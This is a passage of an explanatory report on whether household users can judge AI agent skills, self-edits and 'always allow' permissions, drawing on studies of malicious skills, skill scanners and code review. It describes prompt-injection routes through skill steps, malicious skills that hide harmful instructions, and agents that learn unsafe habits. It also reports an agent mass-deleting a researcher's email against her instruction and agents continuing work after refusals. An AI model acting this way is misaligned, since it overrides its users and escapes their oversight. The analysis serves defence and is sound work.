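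The note about Elsie should include her name, though. Taheri and colleagues point out that an assistant may apply a stored fact to a question asked on someone else's behalf. If the note said only that Carol's child is allergic to penicillin, the agent might mention the allergy when Owen has an ear infection and talk Carol out of the right antibiotic.

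## Can a household user judge a new skill?

The penicillin note is one sentence, and Carol can read all of it. Tuesday's lunch skill is longer, and the agent will use her password and her card when it follows it. She can judge what the skill is for and how much the agent should spend, but not much of the rest, some of which a programmer would also struggle to judge.

### Inside the lunch skill

Suppose the agent wants to save this:

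```
name: top-up-school-lunch
description: Adds money to Elsie's school lunch account.
  Use when the balance falls below $5 or Carol mentions lunch money.

1. Sign in to the school payment site with Carol's saved password.
2. Choose Elsie's account and add $20 from the card ending in 4417.
3. If the site shows a notice, do what it asks and try again.
4. If the payment still fails, run retry.py.
5. Save the receipt in the Family folder.

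Attached: retry.py (60 lines of code)
```

Most agents that use skills now share this layout. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and several dozen products have since adopted. The format requires a name and a description, and the author can then write any instructions. The trigger is the "use when" part of the description.

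| Part | What Carol can check | What she can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Whether this is the job she wanted done | Whether the agent will do only this job |
| Trigger | Whether $5 is a sensible point to top up | What else the agent will take as a mention of lunch money |
| Steps 1 and 2 | The account, the card and the amount | Whether anything will hold the agent to $20 |
| Step 3 | That the agent will obey notices on the site | What those notices will ask for |
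| Step 4 and the code | That there is some code | What the code does |
| Step 5 | Where the receipt goes | What other skills do with that folder |

The $20 is only an instruction, not an enforced spending limit. Li and colleagues point out that the format doesn't require the software to keep an agent within what a skill describes. A separate payment check, like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, could still stop a wrong amount. The skill also has no limit on how often it runs. If Carol remarks that Owen has borrowed her lunch money, the agent might add $20 to Elsie's account.

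Carol can easily understand the wording of step 3 and still underestimate its risk. The step probably helped on Tuesday, when the site had new terms for the agent to accept. But it also lets anyone who can put a notice on that page direct an agent that has Carol's card. She can't check those instructions when she approves the skill, because nobody has written them yet.

A skill's code is the most obvious obstacle for a household user, and asking the agent about it may not help. When an agent runs an attached script, the model normally receives only the result, not the code, so in later sessions the agent may not be able to describe what the script did unless someone has it open the file.

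Skills that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) calls this a composite vulnerability. Suppose Carol has another skill that sends everything new in the Family folder to the grandparents, which made sense when the folder held only photos. Now they also get lunch receipts, and they will get Elsie's medical form if a third skill saves it there. Carol wouldn't discover this by reading the lunch skill more carefully. Gandhi and colleagues found only two such combinations among 1,587 skills from popular software projects, so the problem may be rare, though they were looking for combinations that an attacker could exploit.

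### Trained readers looked at the code

In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) give some reason to doubt that somebody who can read code would judge a skill much better than Carol. They taught 22 students in two cybersecurity courses to decide whether to install a skill. The students had learned to review code, but their earlier courses hadn't covered agents.

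Each of the three practice skills did something useful and had a harmless script. The risk was in the instructions and settings. One skill had the agent add new instructions to its own file, and another kept the agent running after the work session ended. The third, a skill for routine tidying, had the agent "treat related follow-up actions as approved", which is much like Carol's $40 request from Friday.

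When the students found nothing wrong with the script, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. Wen and colleagues saw this in class but didn't collect the students' worksheets, so they can't say how many made the mistake. Eleven students also answered a survey. Before the lesson, only one mentioned checking a skill's instructions, yet six already felt able to decide what should happen before someone installed a skill.

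Most of the problems in malicious skills found in public collections are also in written instructions rather than code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 632 problems in 157 malicious skills, with about 84% in the main instruction file and 8.5% in code.

Carol might therefore have a small advantage, since she would have to read the instructions. But an attacker can disguise a harmful step as ordinary setup or hide text where a reader won't see it. Of the 157 skills, 73% did something their public descriptions gave no reason to expect. Nobody has yet tested household users on whole skill files. They did fairly well in Yan's experiment, where each request described a single action, but a skill may have one bad line among twenty useful ones.

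### Her agent's skill or a stranger's

Carol knows something about the lunch skill that no expert does, because she was there on Tuesday. She knows the agent added $20, used Elsie's account and needed a few tries. If the saved version has $50 or Owen's account, she can tell it is wrong. The skill also wasn't written by a stranger trying to rob her.

An agent can still learn an unsafe skill from a task that went well. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up an automatic step that sends private settings files to a team address, and save this as the standard method. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again. Without the saved skill, the agent would have handled the second request safely.

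In a household version, the payment site might reject Carol's card, so she tells the agent to email her login to her sister, who pays instead. That may be reasonable once. But if the agent saves it as the way to handle a failed payment, it will email the password every time the site has trouble. Carol would probably object to that instruction if she read it, but she wouldn't see it in a one-line summary.

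Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills, including Hermes with its built-in method. Each agent worked through nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, updating its skills as it went. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only its skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

Half of the learning tasks were attacks, far more than any household would meet, and all the agents ran on the same AI model. So the experiment shows that a saved skill can carry harm into a new session, but not how often this would happen to Carol. An automated check on each skill, when the agent wrote it and again when the agent was about to reuse it, cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, which suggests that software can catch much of it.

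When a skill comes from a public collection, Carol has no memory of the task to compare it with, and its author may have written the description to win her approval. But other people have used it, so she can look at reviews and download counts. Seven of the 11 students in Wen and colleagues' survey said they would rely on other people's judgement in some form.

Popularity is a poor guide to whether a skill is safe. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills from two public collections. On ClawHub, the collection for an agent called OpenClaw, the share of skills with signs of malice fell from 4.6% in the least downloaded group to 2.0% in the most downloaded. On SkillsMP, which shows stars instead of downloads, that share showed no trend with popularity. More popular skills also tended to be capable of more damage if something went wrong. A dishonest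 author can also inflate download and star counts.

Neither kind of skill is certain to help. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cites earlier tests in which many public skills brought no improvement and skills that models wrote for themselves sometimes made results worse. It explains that this is partly because no author can foresee every situation. Carol can judge a skill's usefulness well enough by waiting to see whether Elsie gets lunch.

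### Do skill files help their readers?

An agent follows a skill file, and a person may read it before deciding whether to allow it. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) checked 878 cybersecurity skill files for four aids that would let such a reader predict what a skill does and try it out.

| Aid | Share of files | What it might be in the lunch skill |
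|---|---|---|
| What the skill needs | 92.1% | The school login and a payment card |
| What it produces | 63.0% | A $20 payment and a receipt |
| Where it stops | 51.4% | It doesn't cover Owen's account or school trips |
| An example | 19.0% | "Balance was $3.10, added $20, balance is now $23.10" |
| All four | 2.3% | |

The last row shows that only 20 files had all four aids. If the aids had been independent of one another, about 50 files (5.7%) would have had all four. So authors who supplied some of the aids often left out others, and a reader can't take one good sign as evidence that the rest of the file is equally careful.

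Wen used a program that searched for headings and phrases such as "Prerequisites" and "expected output", and didn't check its results against a human reader's. A file could get credit for a "Scope" heading with nothing useful under it. The percentages are therefore approximate and measure whether the aids seem to be present, not whether anyone understood the skill.

A closer look at six of the skills helps explain why examples matter. Only one included a sample of its output. For the other five, Wen had to read the attached code to find details such as which command to run or what the results would contain. Carol, unlike a security specialist, couldn't do that.

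These files were for people who work in security, so skills for household tasks may be plainer. An agent that has just finished a task could also easily supply all four aids. It could state what it needed, what it produced and which account it used, and give Tuesday's payment as an example.

### What a skill can do once it is installed

The agent could already use Carol's password, card and files before she installed a skill, so installing one gives it no new access. But the agent will now follow the skill's instructions about how to use them in every later session, until she removes the skill. Pandey and colleagues call this authority, and they tried to measure how much of it came with each of their 6,309 skills.

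Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run commands on the computer, and a command can do almost anything the user can. About 35% could read files, 31% could change files, 31% could send data over the internet, and 13% could access passwords or similar credentials. Seven in ten had at least one elevated capability, counting these and others.

An AI model inferred these capabilities by reading the files, so the figures describe what a skill appears able to do. When the researchers ran nearly all the skills in an isolated test environment, they saw only about one in twelve run a command. One short run wouldn't use everything in a skill, so the true figure for use probably lies between the inferred and observed figures. Metano Labs employs three of the researchers and makes the scanner, which nobody outside the company has evaluated.

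A household user sees almost none of this when deciding whether to install a skill. The format has an optional field where authors can list tools, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header (12.7%) used it. Of those 770 lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it didn't seem to need, and 22% matched the skill. The figures add up to more than 100% because some lists had both problems.

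Careless authors are only part of the reason. The field can't express access to passwords, which is probably what Carol would most want to know about. The skill's author writes both the list and the rest of the skill, and nothing checks one against the other. Most importantly, the field is there to list tools the agent may use without asking, not really to inform anyone, so Pandey and colleagues describe it as "a grant, not a restriction". Leaving a tool off the list doesn't stop the agent from using it.

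This makes skills different from the Android apps that Felt and colleagues studied. Android enforced its permissions, so an app couldn't use anything it hadn't asked for, and developers tended to ask for too much. Skill authors who fill in the tool list more often include too little. An Android user who read the permissions could see the outer limits of what an app could do, even if the wording was confusing, but even a careful reader of a skill's tool list can't learn the skill's limits from it.

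Some agents follow the list and others ignore it, so the same skill may have different permissions on two products. The user's approval is also generally tied to the skill's name, not the version they looked at. Li and colleagues warn that if the skill's author later changes the instructions, the new version inherits the old approval.

A powerful skill can be legitimate. The lunch skill needs a password, a card and an internet connection to pay for Elsie's lunch. Pandey and colleagues suggest that collections could work out each skill's capabilities for themselves and show them to users before installation. For the lunch skill, such a summary would correctly state that it can read a password and send data over the internet. Carol would still have to know that this is normal for a skill that pays a bill but alarming for one that converts recipes. No one has yet tested whether users make better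 decisions with these summaries.

### How many skills are dangerous?

Published estimates range from about one skill in 600 to more than one in three. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Liu and colleagues looked for skills they could prove were malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from two public collections in January 2026, and an automated search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287. They ran these in isolated test environments with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something that warranted closer review. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

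Other researchers counted warnings. Gandhi and colleagues cite a SkillScan scan that flagged possible weaknesses in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, and a scan by the security company Snyk that reported possible flaws in 36.8% of 3,984. ClawHub's records contain both kinds of count. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the collection's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills. An AI model produced these verdicts using the results of three scanners.

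| Source of the figure | What it counts | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malice that two reviewers confirmed after a test run | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | An automated verdict of "malicious" | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | An automated verdict of "malicious" or "suspicious" | 338 of 6,309 | 5.4% |
| SkillScan | A possible weakness | 26.1% of 31,132 | 26.1% |
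| Snyk | A possible flaw | 36.8% of 3,984 | 36.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | An automated verdict of "suspicious" | 25,504 of 67,453 | 37.8% |

A flagged pattern is something that could matter, such as reading a password or following instructions from a web page. It may be normal, or it may be an honest mistake that an attacker could exploit, like step 3 of the lunch skill. It is malicious only if the skill's author intended harm. *Context Matters* (2026) adds that scanners usually look at a skill by itself, when the software project it belongs to may explain the flagged behavior.

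Human checking lowers the higher figures considerably. Gandhi and colleagues' own scanner reported 59 weaknesses in individual skills among the 1,587 popular ones, and three analysts confirmed 53. Even if each was in a different skill, only about 3% of the skills would be affected. The analysts checked only what the scanner had reported, so there could be other weaknesses.

The count of 157 isn't firm either. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed suspects and found that about 2% were attacks they had missed, which would suggest roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed suspects. Over 90% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the 60-second test. But when Yang, Ying and colleagues re-examined the 157 in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), they found clear evidence of malicious intent in only 95. They judged 34 benign and put the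 remaining 28 in between.

The best-supported estimate is that a fraction of 1% of skills are deliberately malicious, though the true share could be higher or lower. Carol's risk could be much higher or lower than that, because many malicious skills tend to appear at once. More than half of the 157 malicious skills came from a single source, and an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills during one campaign found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. For someone who installs only three well-known skills, an honest author's mistake is probably a bigger danger than malice.

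### What a "scanned" label means

Public collections increasingly run automated scanners on skills, and Carol might see the result as a reassuring label beside each one. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including four that collections use, on 886 malicious skills and 591 benign ones.

The best scanner overall was skill-vetter, which no collection in the study had adopted. With its best-performing AI model, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. That is a d′ of about 3.0, compared with about 1.8 for the people in Yan's experiment, who were judging single actions rather than whole skills. The best scanner that a collection did use missed 4.9% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. ClawHub's own rule-based check, one of three scanners it runs, never flagged a benign skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

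Scanners have the same trouble with rare dangers as users do. Suppose a collection has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, close to Liu and colleagues' rate. A scanner as good as skill-vetter would catch about 149 of them and wrongly flag about 6,300 other skills, so only about one warning in 43 would be correct. But only about one in 8,500 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with one in 625 before the scan. ClawHub's rules alone would miss about 148 of the 160 malicious skills.

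Warnings are even more common in practice. One of ClawHub's scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills there. In the tests, it wrongly flagged between 7% and 22% of benign skills, depending on how Yang and colleagues ran it. The tests left out risky or unclear skills, and ClawHub probably has a lot of those. A user who sees warnings on nearly half of all skills will soon have good reason to ignore the warnings, as people did with browser identity warnings.

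The lunch skill could easily set off a false alarm. Access to passwords or to a program's own files and settings was the most common cause of false alarms, behind 36% of the findings that Yang and colleagues examined. In one case, a scanner blocked a phone-call service for sending a digital key back to the company that had issued it, which is how signing in normally works.

Simpler scanners look for known patterns in code and text, so they tend to miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. Scanners with an AI model are better at finding such instructions but often classify them as unimportant. In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the different models, it detected the problem but let the skill through anyway, partly because it classified some manipulation, including instructions to favor a particular company's products, as a quality issue. Carol would want to know if a shopping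 skill contained such instructions, but a scanner could reasonably pass it as free of malicious software.

Setting a scanner to catch nearly everything doesn't solve the problem. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that could catch 99% of malicious skills, but at that setting it flagged 20% to 25% of benign ones, and about half of those from sources it hadn't seen in training. It also reads only the main instruction file, so it would not check retry.py.

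The scanner's name matters too, because scanners inspect different things. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the skills with any warning were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, flagged 73% of the skills whose final verdict was "malicious". SkillSpector, which checks what the instructions would have an agent do, flagged 7% of them. A clean VirusTotal result is therefore reassuring about the attached code but is weak evidence about the instructions.

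Even the same scanner may give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each AI-based scanner three times with the same model. On the group of skills from Liu and colleagues' 157, the verdict changed for 57% with SkillSpector and 64% with ClawHub's third scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Those were hard cases, and verdicts were steadier on most of the other groups. Still, a skill whose label records one pass might fail if scanned again.

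Some collections may not scan skills at all. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, although Pandey and colleagues report that the site's own documentation describes a scan at installation. A user accustomed to labels on one site could take a missing warning on another as a good sign.

If Carol sees "scanned" beside a skill, she can believe that a program checked one version of it and didn't find enough of what it looks for to block it. A pass from a good scanner makes deliberate theft much less likely. It isn't evidence that the skill works, that it will work with her other skills, or that later versions will be as safe.

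The skill Carol's agent wrote on Tuesday probably has no label, because it never went through a public collection and Hermes leaves its scanner for agent-written skills off by default. The skill would be worth scanning, especially the attached code. But if the agent had written $50 instead of $20, a scanner would not flag the mistake, and Carol would have to catch it herself.

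## Can a household user judge a change to the agent itself?

Carol could compare the lunch skill with what she remembered of Tuesday. She has less to check a self-change against, because it affects how the agent will handle tasks nobody has given it yet. The request is often a diff, with a few lines crossed out and a few added. Programmers approve or reject changes from diffs every working day, so there is plenty of evidence about how well people with training do it.

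### Three changes in one month

Suppose Carol complains in October that the agent's messages are too long. A few days later it proposes this edit to its own instructions:

```
- Tell Carol about anything unusual before you act.
+ Keep messages short. Raise a problem only if it is serious.
```

This looks like a sensible response to her complaint, and she would probably approve it. In Hermes the personality file belongs to the user, but *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent whose personality file the user, other agents or automated processes may keep modifying. The paper says the system has no mechanism for detecting when those edits have made the agent unsuited to its original role.

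The same month, the agent proposes merging three skills, for school lunches, school trips and the after-school club, into one called "pay-school". Hermes does this in the background. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, an AI model reviews the agent's skills about once a week, when the agent has been idle for at least two hours, and may repair, merge or archive them. Without this, an agent that saved a skill every time it solved a problem would end up with dozens of near-duplicates. Hermes takes a backup first and writes a report afterwards, with a list of old and new names if it merged anything.

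The software can't distinguish a skill the agent wrote from one Carol's brother-in-law wrote by hand, so it may rewrite his too. He can "pin" a skill to protect it from this tidying and from deletion, but the agent can still edit it while working. Most people would probably expect a pinned skill to stay unchanged.

The remaining change is Friday's request to stop checking with Carol about purchases under $40.

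### What a diff leaves out

Carol needs to know what the agent will do differently. A diff shows her every change to the text, but the text only partly determines what the agent does. The effect of the October edit depends on what the model classifies as serious, which might or might not include a payment page with an unfamiliar address.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) measured the effect of such an edit. Tallam replaced an agent's self-description, which called for careful answers and openness about uncertainty, with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats, and gave the agent five ambiguous tasks, including how to handle a suspicious payment. Another AI model scored the answers. The score for preferring immediate action rose from 3.0 to 6.0, and the score for acknowledging uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0. The direction of the change isn't surprising, since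 the new description asked for decisiveness, but someone who approved it to get shorter messages might not have expected it to affect how the agent handles suspicious payments.

Merging skills can change what the agent does without adding a new line. Step 3 of the lunch skill was to follow any instructions in a notice on the payment site. If that step goes into "pay-school", the agent will also follow notices on the trip and club sites. Carol may have already approved every sentence in the merged file, but not for use on all three sites.

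Software can judge some edits to an agent's skill files very accurately. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) collected 68 pairs of skill files, before and after an edit, and tested whether software could tell if each edit made the skill seek more sensitive data or less. Keyword rules got 63.2% right. The researchers' method, which represents each version's meaning as a list of numbers and uses the direction of the change, got 91.2%. An advanced AI model got all 68 right.

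Carol could therefore use a model to flag, quite reliably, edits that call for more of her personal information. But the researchers wrote the edits to point clearly one way or the other, and labeled them by their text rather than by what an agent did after reading them. The result shows that software can summarize an edit, which is easier than predicting how the edit will change the agent's behavior.

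### What trained reviewers find

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the program, then approves it or asks for corrections. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied the practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than those people expected. Much of the benefit came from sharing knowledge and suggesting better solutions. The main difficulty for reviewers was understanding the change.

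Reviewers also miss serious problems even when they are looking for them. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers probably came from how willing they were to report a flaw rather than how well they could spot one.

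Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested 146 people, most of them experienced developers, on a common flaw in which a program fails to check what users type into it. Some found the flaw only after the researchers warned them it was there, and 60 never found it. In a later experiment, *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to spot a flaw. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement.

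Carol's diffs are in English, so they are easier to read than code. But a programmer who is unsure about a line of code can trace what it does or run it, and Carol can't do either with "Raise a problem only if it is serious". The experiments on code therefore don't show how often household users would spot a problem. They do suggest that asking someone to look at a diff is a weak safeguard unless the person knows what kind of problem to look for.

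### When there is twice as much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

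| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra changes were approved quickly or not at all.

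The larger size of the changes may have contributed to this, though the company's records can't separate its effect from that of the growing number of changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human reviewers' comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes written with AI, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but they left fewer comments per line.

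None of this visibly damaged the software at He and colleagues' company. Programmers often reverse a change when something turns out to be broken, and the share of changes that were reversals fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against the view that less human review must lead to worse results. Perhaps the human reviewers hadn't been catching many problems, or the AI reviewers caught them instead.

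He and colleagues interpret the result cautiously, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Counting reversals misses some defects, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have applied its "created by AI" label mostly to safer changes.

The reassurance also doesn't apply well to Carol. At the company, an AI tool reviewed most changes, and hundreds of engineers working on the same software could notice when something broke. If Carol approves a bad edit to her agent's instructions, she may be the only person who could notice, and noticing is harder if the agent has stopped mentioning problems.

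Some evidence suggests that people look harder at AI's work when they review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code, but also a finding that many AI-written changes receive no review. Help from AI doesn't seem to make the volume manageable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that reviewing with AI eliminates the difficulty, and suggests that people may adopt it because they are already overloaded.

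### How software professionals answer their own agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower.

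Their lapses followed a pattern, though. About three quarters (76.6%) checked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to let an agent read than do other things. A household user could sort requests in much the same way without knowing any programming, as long as it was clear what kind of request each one was. An edit to the agent's instructions is harder to sort because what looks like a change of wording may have the same effect as a change of privileges.

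Saying no was also less decisive than people expected. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that refusing one action differs from ruling out a whole approach, and that current tools don't let users say which they mean. If Carol rejected the October edit, the agent might later save "Carol prefers short messages without minor warnings" as a fact, which could have nearly the same effect as the edit.

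### "Always allow" is a change to the agent

Tapping "always allow" changes the agent more than most edits to its instructions would, because the software will no longer request permission where it used to. But the request doesn't show the user how the agent will change. The button may appear beside "allow once" on a message about a single email.

For connected apps, OpenAI offers up to four settings, depending on the app and the account:

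| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information, but not change anything |
| Allow low-risk actions | Whatever the software considers low-risk; it may ask about the rest or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports |

Carol can understand the difference between reading and changing. "Low-risk" is harder, because the software classifies each action as it comes up. OpenAI says an action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo, and gives examples such as sending an email, making a purchase or sharing health information. If the software applied those examples strictly, "low-risk" would be a fairly cautious choice, but Carol can't see in advance which actions the software will count as low-risk.

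She can also change the setting without opening the settings page. When ChatGPT asks about one action, the choices may include allowing it once, allowing future low-risk actions on the same account, or always allowing supported actions on that account. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" for actions that require additional safety review, and the standard account-wide menu has no "allow all". A saved approval doesn't override the software's other safety protections.

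Programmers use such options heavily. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to skip some prompts by June 2026, and they often made it very broad. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all command-line users or only of those with rules. Even if they are shares of those with rules, nearly a quarter of command-line users had given the agent almost unlimited permission. The share with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

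This isn't necessarily careless, because some people run agents in an isolated environment where a mistake can't do much harm. 82.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said that made them more willing to grant permission. But a rule about Python sounds narrow because it names one thing, even though a Python program can delete files, send email or do almost anything else on the computer. "Always allow school payments" would sound just as narrow to Carol, but it would cover whatever the merged skill does on three websites. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't think users should be able to disable the mode's check by accident.

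Software can grant itself standing permission on the user's behalf. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a system that shows a person each proposed change to an agent's memory as a diff to approve. If the person always approves a certain kind of change, an optional feature starts allowing it automatically after a set number of consistent decisions.

That saves effort if the approvals reflect what the person wants. Salerno and colleagues argue that they often reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. Suppose a user approves 97% of requests without reading any of them, and the system needs ten approvals in a row. There is about a 74% chance (0.97^10) that the system would classify this user as trusting the agent after the first ten requests and stop asking. Even Yan's participants, who chose their own rules, let through more overreach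 than the people who had set none.

### Twenty small changes

Carol could judge each change fairly well and still end up with an agent she wouldn't have chosen. Suppose every change she approves has a 2% chance of doing harm that she fails to notice. That would be true if 5% of proposed changes were harmful and she caught 60% of those, which is about the share of overreach that Yan's participants refused when they judged every action. If the risks are independent, then after 20 changes:

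chance of at least one unnoticed harm = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

If the weekly tidying changed one skill each time, Carol would reach 20 changes in under five months. The chance that at least one harmful change gets through depends heavily on the assumed 2% risk per change. Over 20 changes, it would be 18% if the risk were 1%, and 64% if the risk were 5%. If Carol caught only 13.6% of the harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the 64% would fall to about 59%.

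Leshin and colleagues use the same formula to combine the risks of an agent's skills, then adjust the result for how often the agent uses each one. With 20 equally risky skills used equally often, the adjusted figure is 2% again. That is the risk from a typical use, which is useful for comparing agents. The 33% is the chance that at least one skill has something wrong with it, which matters more to someone deciding whether her agent needs a thorough check.

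Real changes aren't independent. If one bad habit in the agent caused most of the harmful changes, they would tend to cluster, and the chance of having none would be higher than the formula implies. But some changes cause harm only in combination, as the merged skill and the shorter messages might. The agent could obey a strange notice on the trip site and then not mention it because it judged the notice too minor. The formula doesn't account for such combinations, and someone reviewing either diff alone would miss the problem.

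### Agents that got worse with practice

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% before the practice, and the share of requests on which it produced something harmful rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, and only the notes were new.

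The same researchers tested a problem closer to household life, using 40 short histories they had written for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, certain actions had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time repeated those actions in more than 60% of cases, even though doing so went against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, so it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But a note such as "the customer was pleased with the refund" may be true, and someone reviewing it would have no reason to reject it.

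In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave agents only harmless tasks to learn from, including simulated household chores, and then tested them on harmful instructions. All seven models became less safe. In the household tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet complied with 30.1% of the harmful instructions before gaining experience and 39.0% afterwards. When the researchers made the prompt equally long without adding any experience, the rate generally stayed close to its original level, so the content of the lessons was responsible for the increase.

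The lessons described how to get things done and hardly ever when to stop. Each lesson was harmless on its own, but the agent behaved unsafely more often as it consulted more of them at once, and none of the models recovered as practice continued. Records of past refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

Carol isn't going to give her agent harmful instructions, so these percentages are a poor measure of her own risk, and the models are older than those in current products. A more relevant risk is that someone else's instructions could reach the agent through an email or a web page. An agent with a file full of successful shortcuts might be more likely to follow those instructions, and no single approval would have caused the change.

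Restoring an old version of a file may not restore the old behavior either. In Tallam's experiment, the agent built up memories while it had the decisive self-description. Tallam then restored the careful self-description but left those memories in place. The careful agent had scored 2.0 for decisiveness and the edited one 7.0. The restored agent scored 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained.

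But those memories recorded users asking for speed and confidence, so the agent may simply have been doing what its users wanted. Tallam didn't test a careful agent that had gathered similar memories without the edit, which would have shown how much of the shift came from the users. The experiment is also very small. Still, if Carol undid the October edit by restoring the old line in the file, she would be wrong to assume that everything was as before.

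### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going while she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer it was working on.

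*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the model has room to continue. The summary left out her instruction. She called it a "rookie mistake", but a household user probably wouldn't have known that compaction existed, and nothing in the instruction could have warned her that it might be lost.

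*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the situation with an older open-weight model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction, but it made unauthorized deletions in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's rule. When the researchers restated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions out of 100. In a different set of tests, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that agents crossed the user's boundaries 87% of the time when the summary omitted them, but never when it preserved them. Keeping the rule in the model's context clearly helps a great deal, but the 13 sessions show that it doesn't guarantee the agent will follow the rule.

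Yue's rule was a stored instruction that the software didn't enforce. If the software had let the agent read her email but not delete it, she wouldn't have lost any email even after the instruction was lost. A user might feel safer after approving a stored note such as "Never delete email without permission", but the software wouldn't enforce that note either.

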